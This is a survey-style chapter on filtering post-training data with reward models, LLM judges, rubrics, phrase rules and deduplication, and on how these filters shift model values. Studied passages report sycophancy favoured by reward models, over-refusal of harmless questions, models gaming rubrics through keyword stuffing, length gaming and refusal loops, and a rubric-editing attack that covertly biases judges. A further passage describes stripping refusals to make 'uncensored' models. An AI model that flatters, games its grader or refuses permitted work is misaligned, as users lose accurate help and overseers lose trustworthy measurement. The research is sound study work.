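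Llama 3's developers had a similar problem with a stricter filter for code, which kept only answers that a judge gave full marks for correctness and style. Test results initially fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. The developers then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

### Filtering by the worst answer

Some developers use scores to remove prompts deliberately. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, reasoned that an unclear prompt will produce at least some bad answers, so the quality of a prompt's worst answer is a good indication of how good the prompt is. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts from real users and scored the answers with the reward model ArmoRM. For DPO, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.

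The RIP filter keeps a prompt only if the rejected answer scores above the median for rejected answers and is longer than their median length, and the gap between the chosen and rejected scores is below the median gap. Only 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts, or 23%, passed. On AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, DPO on these prompts gave a win rate of 57.8%, compared with 48.4% for DPO on all the prompts. Filtering also helped on two other tests and with a 70-billion-parameter model.

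RIP also removed almost all the unsafe prompts. The researchers had GPT-4 answer each prompt three times and classed the prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 declined at least once for safety reasons. By this measure, filtering reduced the share of unsafe prompts from 12.27% to 0.00%. The condition on the rejected answer's score alone reduced it to 0.04%, and the condition on its length alone reduced it to 0.02%. Yu and colleagues explain that rejected answers to unsafe prompts are typically short and low-scoring, probably because many are refusals.

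The researchers present this filtering as a possible safety benefit. However, a prompt that GPT-4 declines once in three attempts could be a legitimate borderline question, and the filtered data contains almost no examples of good and bad ways to handle one. The starting model had already been through safety training and may have retained its effects. The researchers left safety evaluation to future work, so the filter's effect on refusals is unknown.

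### Values inherited from the base model

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can still rank answers differently. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each model score 263 words as possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

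The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had sorted into two categories. Agency covers individual goals and includes words such as "success" and "skills", while communion covers relationships and includes words such as "love" and "friends".

On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect the words' meanings and not just their familiarity. The effect size (Cohen's d), which compares the difference between groups with the spread within them, was 0.40 to 0.43, which the researchers call medium. Both groups still gave communion words high scores. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and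 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, so some of that difference may come from a tendency to score certain words highly regardless of the question.

The difference between agency and communion seems to start in pretraining. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma language models assign to the words, even in versions that had only been pretrained.

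The researchers then tested whether more preference data would remove the gap between reward models built on different base models. Using identical settings, they trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on either 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. The choice of dataset had little effect, but training on more data narrowed the gap, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially.

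Even this wasn't enough for every base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based one persisted at the largest amount of data. Another team trained Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these also differed markedly. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this may also preserve the base model's biases.

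One-word answers make this bias easy to see. In a full answer, correctness and clarity also affect the score, so the bias may have much less influence on an ordinary filter. The bias is most likely to matter when good answers differ mainly in their priorities, as with advice on whether to leave one's family for a better job. Replacing a Gemma-based reward model with a Llama-based one could then change which advice passes the filter, even if the two models do equally well on standard tests.

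### Features that raise the score

Training on comparisons also gives reward models preferences that developers may not have intended. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset intended to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open project. One was trained on other data alone, and the other on the same data plus these pairs. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how much each feature changed the score with the others held constant.

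Harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones without the Anthropic data, but 2.09 points higher with it, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Adding the data reduced the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 points to 0.81. The model trained on the Anthropic data also gave higher scores to refusals and to texts with a positive tone. A filter based on its scores would therefore tend to favour polished, cheerful answers, as well as helpful and harmless ones.

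This model still ranked 26% of the pairs the opposite way from the human raters, even though it had trained on those pairs. The earlier model had made the same mistake on most of these (18% of all pairs) and had ranked the rest (8%) correctly.

Some of these disagreements probably come from unreliable human labels. GPT-4 Turbo rated the responses in 73% of the pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. Among the rest, it agreed with the human raters on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but only 34% of those that both ranked incorrectly. The reward models and GPT-4 Turbo therefore tended to differ from the human labels on the same pairs. Developers who check a reward model against a judge model like GPT-4 Turbo could miss errors that the two share.

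Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the texts in a different style while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by 3 percentage points. Of the five features they tested, only changes in how positive a text sounded had a significant effect, and these raised the odds of a new disagreement by 12 to 13%.

### Length, formatting and agreement

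Reward models have long been known for favouring long answers, but some newer ones do the opposite. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one from OpenAssistant. For each school mathematics problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The older model was much more likely to pick the correct answer when that answer was padded than when it was concise. Several of the newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to counter length bias, were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was padded.

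All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. The models even gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. A filter based on these scores would tend to discard answers that admit doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

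The researchers also tested whether a reward model scores answers higher when they agree with the user. They selected questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt and checked whether the model now scored the suggested answer highest.

| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
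| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant (older) | 63% | 60% |

Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by finding a direction for each bias in the reward model's internal activations and removing it. This didn't work for agreement, because the changes that made a model agree less with mistaken users also made it agree less with correct ones, or caused other problems.

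A bias that is obvious in specially constructed pairs may matter less in ordinary selection. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each prompt, the correlation between length and score within each prompt had an average absolute value of only 0.10. Removing the length direction reduced it to 0.04.

Formatting can also affect scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that mark bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a more demanding test, made from pairs of answers that people voted on. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will rank these pairs incorrectly.

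Written principles don't always keep a bias out of the scores. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma choose between answers using the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They fitted a reward model to these choices, with a separate weight for each behaviour in a rubric. The weight for sycophancy was positive, so sycophancy raised an answer's score. Developers can see the weights, so they can correct this by requiring undesirable behaviours to have a weight of zero or below.

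### From biased scores to a biased model

A bias toward a trait in the reward model's scores doesn't necessarily become a bias in the trained model. The candidate answers may hardly differ in that trait, or other features may influence the score more.

Most of these studies tested only part of the process by which reward-model scores could affect a language model's behaviour. Christian and colleagues and Revel and colleagues measured only the scores. Fein and colleagues used scores to select the best of 64 answers, but didn't train a language model on the selected answers. Djuhera and colleagues and Yu and colleagues trained models on filtered data, but mainly tested their abilities. Africa and Mani tested the whole process with a Skywork reward model and found that sycophancy rose only slightly, even though Skywork models often give higher scores to answers that agree with mistaken users.

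Lamparth and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, but used RL instead of filtering. The scores came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that penalised uncertainty in the tests by Fein and colleagues. With the original scores, the language model expressed no more confidence than before training, so this bias didn't carry over.

The bias did appear when they tried to correct a different one. To discourage long answers, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its results on a multiple-choice test didn't change. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, so a length penalty further rewards leaving them out. A length limit in a data filter could have the same effect.

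Correcting a bias in a reward model can move the problem to another trait, and developers can easily miss this if they test only the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers aren't enough to tell such a correction from a successful one, even when the true quality of every answer is known. They recommend using the corrected scores for best-of-k or training with at least two language models, then checking the models' answers for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

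## Language models as judges and the rubrics they apply

A reward model learns its preferences from comparisons, so developers have to run tests to find out what those preferences are. For a language model judge, developers write the criteria in a rubric. Anyone with access to the rubric can read what it is meant to reward, although the judge may not follow it.

### From criteria to a pass mark

The judge's prompt contains the user's question, a candidate answer and the rubric, and the judge often returns a short explanation with its score. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) advises rubric writers to use criteria that are either true or false, cover one point each and contain everything the judge needs. "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "Mentions the capital city of Canada" because the judge doesn't have to know the capital. "The response must be accurate" is too vague.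 As a rule of thumb, the model should fail about half of the criteria, because a rubric that every answer fully meets doesn't separate good answers from bad ones.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends weighting criteria so that factual correctness counts for more than style, and adding negative criteria for common or dangerous mistakes. In *MetaRubric* (2026), each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the judge decides only whether the answer shows the behaviour described.

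Small changes in the points a rubric assigns can change what a model learns. Suppose a rubric is used to score the four answers to the question about mixing cleaning products. It gives 5 points for naming the dangerous pairs correctly and 2 for mentioning professional help. It takes off 1 point for opening with praise, and also takes off points for repetition. The pass mark is 5.

| Answer | Score if repetition costs 1 | Score if repetition costs 3 |
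|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, two sentences | 5 | 5 |
| Correct, a page long, repeated warnings | 6 | 4 |
| Flattering, with one pair wrong | −1 | −1 |

With the lighter penalty, the long answer scores highest and becomes the training example. With the heavier penalty, the long answer fails and the two-sentence answer is used instead. The refusal scores 0 either way because a refusal can't meet any of the rubric's criteria.

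When a rubric adds up points, a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. Setting a separate pass mark for each criterion prevents this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LegalOne* for a family of models trained on Chinese law. A general-purpose language model graded each example from 1 to 10 on five qualities and overall, and the developers discarded any example with a score below 7. An example with five 9s and one 6 would fail despite averaging 8.5. If each score had an independent 90% chance of reaching 7, only 53% of examples would pass. Real scores are probably correlated, so more would pass, but a score below 7 for style alone would still remove a sound legal argument.

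Judges can't always reliably distinguish a 6 from a 7, so some developers treat borderline cases separately. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes training a model to grade psychiatric consultations. Five leading language models scored each example from 1 to 5, and the developers used it for SFT only if enough of the five agreed. They set the rest aside for preference training. Because very high and very low scores were rare, they also took examples that scored 2 or 4, rewrote them to be clearly bad or clearly good, and had the judges check the results.

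A filter that keeps only the examples on which judges agree probably discards many questions with no settled answer, so an assistant trained on the rest would see few examples of how to handle them.

### What the wording favours

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a judge that graded general English data on a three-point scale for three qualities, including accuracy and tone. If each quality was worth one point, as the description suggests, tone counted as much as accuracy. A correct answer in the wrong tone would then miss full marks and need a high reward-model score to be kept. The judge graded code on a two-point scale, for identifying bugs and understanding what the user wanted, and didn't consider tone.

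The description of the filter doesn't define good tone. In later rounds, tone depended both on the judge and on instructions the developers gave the model about tone, style and formatting when it wrote the candidate answers. If every candidate follows such instructions, the judge has less variation in tone to choose from.

The legal rubric in *LegalOne* covers the following qualities:

- sound and complete reasoning
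- a stable position throughout the reasoning
- a final answer that matches the reasoning
- concision
- fluent writing in a consistent legal style

None of these criteria concerns whether the answer admits uncertainty. The second criterion penalises unexplained changes of perspective or conclusion. Reasoning that tries one reading of a statute and then abandons it can pass only if the judge considers the change explained. A filter like this could favour reasoning that reaches its conclusion without visible doubt.

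The 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a rubric with more detailed rules on manner. The developers used it to score answers during RL. It discourages answers that open by praising the user or the question, and answers that explain why they are good. It also covers how naturally the answer fits the conversation. The developers caution that the rubric may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous. In the cleaning example, the rubric would count against the flattering answer, but it might also count against one that expressed uncertainty about a pair.

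Some newer judge prompts try to rule out this kind of preference. The prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) forbids the judge to reward length, headings, confident wording or polish by themselves. Extra content counts only if it is correct, relevant and useful, and a short answer that meets the criterion loses no points. If a factual claim essential to the task is false, the score can't exceed 40. One prompt in *MetaRubric* similarly rules out credit for "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty". These instructions are good evidence of the biases developers expect from judges, but they do little to show that judges comply.

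Developers can also look for problems during training. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that revises the rubric while a model trains with RL. A language model examines individual answers for signs that the model in training is exploiting the rubric, then recommends either fixing a flaw or raising the standard. It receives examples of such exploitation, including stuffing an answer with the rubric's keywords, sycophancy, "length gaming" and "refusal loops". A rubric written to measure quality can therefore reward the traits that concern people who study a model's values.

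### Graders that read a policy

Some developers grade answers against a written policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how the company did this for its o-series reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model prompts sorted by safety category, together with the text of the policy for that category. The model writes out its reasoning, referring to the policy, and then answers.
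3. A reward model that can also read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI uses the scores to filter them.
4. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. The model has to learn what the policy contains and how to apply it, because it can no longer look it up.
5. The same reward model then provides a score for RL.

OpenAI calls the grader a reward model, but like a judge, it applies written criteria. Because OpenAI uses the same grader for both data filtering and RL, an error can affect the model twice. If the grader applied the policy on dangerous chemicals too strictly, it could remove helpful answers about cleaning products from the fine-tuning data and then give such answers low rewards in RL.

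OpenAI reports that o1, one of the resulting models, was better than its earlier GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that resembled them. That comparison is between whole models, so it can't show how much the filter contributed.

Li and colleagues also hid the rules from the model they were training. The model that wrote the training examples could consult statutes and procedures drawn up by legal experts. Before grading, a strong language model rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of these materials, so that it read as the writer's own knowledge. They did this to prevent invented citations, since real users rarely supply the relevant law. But the trained model also sees legal claims without the sources behind them.

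Other researchers have adapted OpenAI's method. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues combined existing open safety datasets, generated reasoning grounded in written policies, and filtered the results strictly to about 1,000 examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses stronger reasoning models as teachers for weaker ones and finds that larger teachers handle the training prompts more safely, so the choice of teacher matters as well as the policy.

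It is harder to trace how the companies' published statements of intended behaviour reach the data. OpenAI publishes a general statement, the Model Spec, but its account of deliberative alignment refers to internal safety policies. The two may overlap, but the Model Spec isn't necessarily the text the grader used.

Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method, used written principles to grade answers. According to OpenAI's comparison of the methods, the model was trained only on the resulting labels, not on the principles themselves. A principle could therefore affect the model only through the grader's choices, which can depart from the text. Gemma, for example, favoured sycophancy when grading under Anthropic's published constitution for Claude.

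### How closely judges follow the rubric

Reversing a rubric can test whether a judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. The researchers kept the conversation and the answer the same and had a small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of the pairs when Gemma was the judge and 32.2% when Llama was. Some of the rewritten criteria may not have been true opposites, because the researchers checked only some of them, by hand. Even so, such low rates suggest that the verdicts often depended on a general impression of the answer.

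A judge's verdicts can also change when it repeats the same grading task. *Prosa* (2026), a test built from real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, had GPT-4.1 grade the same model three times at a setting meant to remove randomness, and dropped any criterion on which the verdict changed. It also dropped criteria that all 16 tested models met, criteria that none met, and criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. The last rule assumes that the overall ranking is right. If the highest-scoring models were overconfident, the rule could remove a criterion that rewards admitting doubt.

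Two models can apply the same rubric differently. Djuhera and colleagues had a Llama model and a Qwen model of similar size rate the clarity of prompts in 30,000 examples from each of their two datasets. The Qwen model rated far more prompts "excellent". The researchers considered this a bias and chose the Llama model. Their strict filter accepted only prompts rated "excellent", so using the Qwen model would have let many more through.

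Many pipelines also have a model grade its own answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b graded its own answers for LLM-jp-4, and versions of Llama 3 graded Llama 3's training data, most of which was model-generated. If a judge gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, this filtering will tend to reinforce the model's existing habits.

A similar problem arises when developers use the same judge for training and testing. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a model trained by RL with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 81 test prompts, the model's average score from Gemini rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after training. GPT-5.4-mini scored the original model at 0.772 and the trained model at 0.795, a gain of 0.023 rather than 0.039. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 with Gemini and from 25 to 26 with GPT-5.4-mini. Part of the gain may therefore be specific to how Gemini scores answers. However,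 GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written answers, and the researchers note that this could also explain the difference.

The choice of judge sometimes makes little difference to overall quality. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the prompts, rubrics and starting model fixed and changed only the judge that provided rewards during RL. Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading commercial model produced models of similar quality. The researchers argue that reliably applying the rubric matters more in a judge than general capability. But they tested the trained models on hard prompts, creative writing and legal tasks, so the models could still have differed in how often they refused or how confident they sounded.

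### Changing only the rubric

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed a judge's rubric and measured the effect on models trained with DPO on the judge's choices. They kept the judge and the pairs of answers fixed. They wanted to show that someone could bias a judge without detection, so they looked for rubric edits that largely preserved its accuracy on a standard set of human preferences but lowered it on a second set.

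In blind comparisons, both human and language-model reviewers preferred the edited rubrics to the original. But in the worst cases, the edited rubrics reduced the judge's agreement with human raters on the second set by 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 points for harmlessness.

The bias carried over to the trained models. An independent judge compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with the edited rubrics and one with the original. If the edits had made no difference, each would have won about half the time. The version trained with the edited rubrics won 40% to 43% of comparisons on helpfulness and 24% to 42% on harmlessness, depending on the training and test data. In one example, a rubric that favoured brevity led the model to give one-token answers where a short explanation would have been better. In another, a rubric that treated not engaging as the safest choice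 led it to refuse harmless questions. Ding and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

The researchers designed these edits to cause harm, so the edits show how much a rubric can matter, not how much it usually does. The control conditions are closer to ordinary practice. In one, the researchers had a model rewrite the rubric without feedback on the judge's performance. In another, they improved the rubric only on the standard set, as a careful developer might. The table shows how often the judge then agreed with human raters on the second set.

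| Second set | Original rubric | Rewritten without feedback | Improved on the standard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real user questions | 61.9% | 57.2% | 60.4% |
| Helpfulness, creative tasks | 59.1% | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| Harmlessness, first pair of datasets | 82.6% | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Harmlessness, second pair of datasets | 69.8% | 67.7% | 65.1% |

Well-meant edits to a rubric can therefore shift a judge by a few points, in either direction, on questions the developers haven't checked. The researchers didn't train models with these rubrics, so the effect on trained models' behaviour is unknown.

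A majority vote among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points of the lost agreement, probably because the edited rubric shifted all three in a similar way. Checking the rubric against an additional set of human preferences helped more in some cases, but it didn't reduce the largest drop, which was 27.9 points.

This experiment used preference training, where the judge only has to pick the better of two answers. The same edits would change which answers a rejection-sampling filter keeps if it used the same judge, but Ding and colleagues didn't test such a filter.

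### A judge filter on two open datasets

A neutral-sounding criterion can change what a dataset is about, as it did when Djuhera and colleagues filtered the Tulu and SmolTalk collections. Their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated how clear, specific and well structured each prompt was, and the share it rated "excellent" varied widely by subject. These ratings probably caused much of the drop in requests for information.

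| Type of prompt | Rated excellent in Tulu | Rated excellent in SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96% | 88% |
| Coding | 71% | 82% |
| Creative writing | 46% | 45% |
| Seeking information | 34% | 43% |
| Seeking advice | 26% | 48% |

A mathematics prompt in Tulu was more than three times as likely to pass this part of the filter as a request for advice. People often describe personal problems vaguely, and a good assistant has to be able to respond to vague requests. Requests for advice are also likely to show a model's priorities most clearly. In single exchanges, the reward model made the imbalance worse because it gave more very low scores to answers to creative tasks and requests for advice.

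The judge was much less selective about answers. It graded answers in longer conversations from 0 to 5, and nearly 90% of these conversations got a 5, so requiring the top score removed few of them. Its ratings of prompts also reflected superficial faults. It rated one role-playing conversation "poor" partly because a name was misspelt and partly because the assistant spoke first, although it gave the assistant's side full marks.

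In the repaired mixture, a prompt from a depleted category could pass with a rating of only "good" if its answer's reward was in the top quarter for such prompts. With the full collections, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.6 on the 14 tests after training on the repaired mixture, compared with 50.3 for Tulu and 51.4 for SmolTalk. The small lead over SmolTalk fell to 0.1 points after DPO. Merging the two collections without any filter gave 50.7, even though the merged set had more than twice as many examples as the repaired mixture. The researchers used quartiles as natural cut-offs and didn't test others because of the computation required.

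They also labeled every example with a safety classifier, but didn't filter on the labels. The classifier marked 97.4% of Tulu and 99.1% of SmolTalk as safe. The examples it flagged included ordinary medical advice and a request for help programming a casino game, so filtering on the labels would have removed some harmless material.

Almost all of the 14 tests measure ability: knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, comes close to measuring a value, and its results were mixed. The table gives the scores for the two samples and the two filtered mixtures.

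| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu sample | 50.8 | 43.0 |
| SmolTalk sample | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Strict filter | 52.4 | 39.2 |
| Repaired mixture | 54.4 | 40.4 |

The larger model scored highest after training on the repaired mixture, but the smaller model scored lower after training on either filtered mixture than on either original sample. In the full-size runs, the choice of dataset affected scores more than the filter did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.4 after training on Tulu, 55.7 after SmolTalk, and 53.2 after the repaired mixture of the two.

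## Phrase rules, format rules and duplicate removal

Filters based on reward models and judges score every example. Many other filters only search for a phrase, count characters or look for copies, so developers can run them over millions of examples with very little compute. A rule that removes certain words or layouts also removes whatever content tends to appear with them, though technical reports usually cover these filters in a sentence or two, as cleaning.

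### Phrases and refusals

In the early rounds of post-training, Llama 3's developers found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in their data. They wrote rules to delete or edit the problem examples. For apologies, they identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and balanced the proportion of examples containing them, though they don't give the proportion they aimed for.

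Balancing is safer than deleting every match because refusals often open with an apology. Suppose refusals make up 10% of a dataset, and an apology appears in 60% of refusals and 2% of other answers. Deleting every example with an apology would reduce refusals to 4.3% of the data, even if the developers only wanted a less apologetic tone.

Some developers have deliberately deleted refusals from their training data. In 2023, many open chat models, including WizardLM, learned from ChatGPT's answers, so they also learned to refuse as ChatGPT did. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford proposes removing as many refusals and biased answers as possible, then training on the rest exactly as before. Hartford adapted a script that others had written for a similar model, ran it on WizardLM's data and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on what remained.

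One of the refusals Hartford quotes helps explain the appeal. The prompt is a request for a way to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, as a spy might, and the response is a refusal to assist with espionage.

A phrase list can find an answer like that, but it can miss biased answers, which have no standard wording. A reader commenting on the post asked how Hartford would recognise biased answers, and whether removing them would just add a different bias. The post gives little evidence of the method's effects, since its only test prompt is a request for insults. In the model card for a larger version, *WizardLM 33B V1.0 Uncensored*, Hartford cautions that no such model is "truly uncensored", because LLaMA has ethical leanings.

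A more recent phrase rule targets political content. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports that some teacher models occasionally wrote reasoning and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. NVIDIA removed every example that matched patterns such as "our nation/party" and "our values". This rule is meant to affect the model's values, whereas most phrase rules do so by accident. It may also remove more than NVIDIA intended, such as a charity's draft mission statement that contains "our values", unless the full patterns are narrower than the published examples.

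### Answers about the model itself

A model trained on another model's answers can learn to introduce itself by the other model's name. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the developers removed "mistaken self-identification data" from the model's post-training data, along with duplicates, unsafe or toxic answers and some personal information. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the passage word for word. Neither report explains how the developers found the mistaken examples or how many they removed.

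Searching for the names of other companies' models would probably find most answers that claim to come from those models, but it would also find answers that merely discuss them. LLM-jp-4's developers avoided this problem by removing every question about the model and writing replacements. This took extra work but gave them more control over what the model learned about itself.

Google's developers also added data that encourages models to hedge, refuse and attribute claims to the text in the prompt. They report that this made the models more factual without harming other results. A phrase rule that deletes apologies could remove such examples, because "I'm sorry, but I don't know" is an apology and arguably a refusal, as well as the honest answer to many questions.

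### Language, layout and length

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers used format rules, among other methods, to make the model's reasoning more readable than its predecessor's. To build a small initial fine-tuning set, they used the predecessor to generate several solutions to each of thousands of problems. They kept solutions with a correct answer and a readable format, using rules to detect repetition and mixed languages. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote these solutions and translated the reasoning into the language of the question.

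For a later and much larger set, they sampled from a version of the model that had been through RL. They kept only correct answers and discarded any reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples.

DeepSeek-R1's developers wanted its reasoning to appeal to users as well as to be correct. They preferred reasoning in the first person and had human annotators rewrite examples in a more conversational style for a language model to imitate. DeepSeek-R1 writes "I" more often than its forerunner, which tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns. The developers acknowledge that this style may "elicit unwarranted trust from users", and they attribute the style to their own design choices, not to humanlike intelligence. Because they combined filtering with rewriting, it isn't clear how much the filters contributed.

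Other developers have similar language rules. The pipeline in *Step 3.5 Flash* uses specialised models to find unnatural mixing of languages, and 871,000 examples remained after all its filters. For its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI dropped answers in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it could also remove a one-sentence answer that translates "good morning" into Chinese.

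Length limits are even simpler. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model write conversations for post-training. Their length filter reduced the average answer from 227 to 180 tokens, so the models they trained learned from answers about a fifth shorter.

A minimum length removes short examples. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) compared fine-tuning on all examples of up to 4,096 tokens with fine-tuning on only those of at least 256. The average test score rose only slightly, from 30.5 to 30.9, but one mathematics score rose from 15.8 to 20.4 and two reasoning scores fell by more than a point each. Higher minimums, such as 1,024 tokens, removed much of the data and lowered scores, especially in reasoning and mathematics.

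These tests don't cover refusals or tone, which a length limit could also change. A minimum length would remove most brief refusals, along with brief correct answers. A maximum length could make a model sound more confident, as the length penalty did in the RL experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

### How duplicate removal works

Developers remove duplicates because a repeated example counts several times in training and because models tend to memorise text that appears often in the training data. They usually start with the method that needs the least compute, then use methods that find less exact matches.

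Exact matching finds identical copies. For each example, a program computes a hash, a short code that depends on every character, and keeps one example per code. Olmo 3's developers used this method on web pages for pretraining and removed 66% of the pages that had passed their earlier filters. Exact matching misses copies that differ by even one comma, because the change produces a different hash.

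Developers find near-copies by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. They usually measure Jaccard similarity, the number of different runs that two texts share divided by the number of different runs in both together. For example, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that question" each have nine words and therefore five runs of five words. They share four of the six different runs, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Olmo 3's developers set their threshold at 0.80, which would keep both sentences. In a long document, changing one word would hardly affect the similarity.

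Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so Olmo 3's developers used a shortcut called MinHash. It reduces each document to a list of numbers, designed so that the chance of two documents having the same number at any position equals their Jaccard similarity, s. The developers divided the numbers into 26 groups of 11 and compared two documents only if at least one whole group matched. The probability of this is

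1 − (1 − s^11)^26

which is 90% when s is 0.8 but only 1.3% when s is 0.5. The developers then checked the actual overlap between the documents that matched. This step removed another 24% of the documents.

Llama 3's developers used semantic deduplication to catch near-copies that share few words. They computed an embedding for each complete conversation and grouped the conversations into clusters. Within each cluster, they sorted the conversations from highest to lowest by quality score multiplied by difficulty score. They then worked down the list, keeping a conversation only if its cosine similarity to every earlier one, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, was below a threshold. This procedure therefore favoured higher-scoring conversations over their near-copies.

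Near-duplicates can differ in ways that matter. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of preparing data for an image generator, gives the example of a clock drawn many times with the hands in different positions. Removing all but one drawing makes the model less likely to memorise the clock, but it could also make it harder for the model to learn to tell the time. In OpenAI's case, deduplication removed almost a quarter of the images with no obvious harm. Human raters slightly preferred a model trained on the deduplicated data to one trained on the full data.

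Removing duplicates doesn't always help. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human preference dataset produced much weaker models than another, and deduplication didn't close the gap.

### Refusals that look like duplicates

A dataset can contain nearly the same refusal attached to many different requests. If 1,000 of its 10,000 examples are similarly worded refusals, deduplicating the answers removes most of the refusals but few of the other answers.

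| | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Other answers | 9,000 | 8,500 | 94% |
| All examples | 10,000 | 8,700 | 87% |
| Refusals as a share of all examples | 10% | 2.3% | |

Refusals fall from 10% of the data to 2.3%, although nobody decided that the model should see fewer of them.

Refusals tend to follow a pattern. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a search for common refusal phrases in 256 examples from a safety dataset. Most of the examples with a refusal opened with it and then gave a reason. But the reasons vary with the request, so real refusals may be less alike than the ones in this example.

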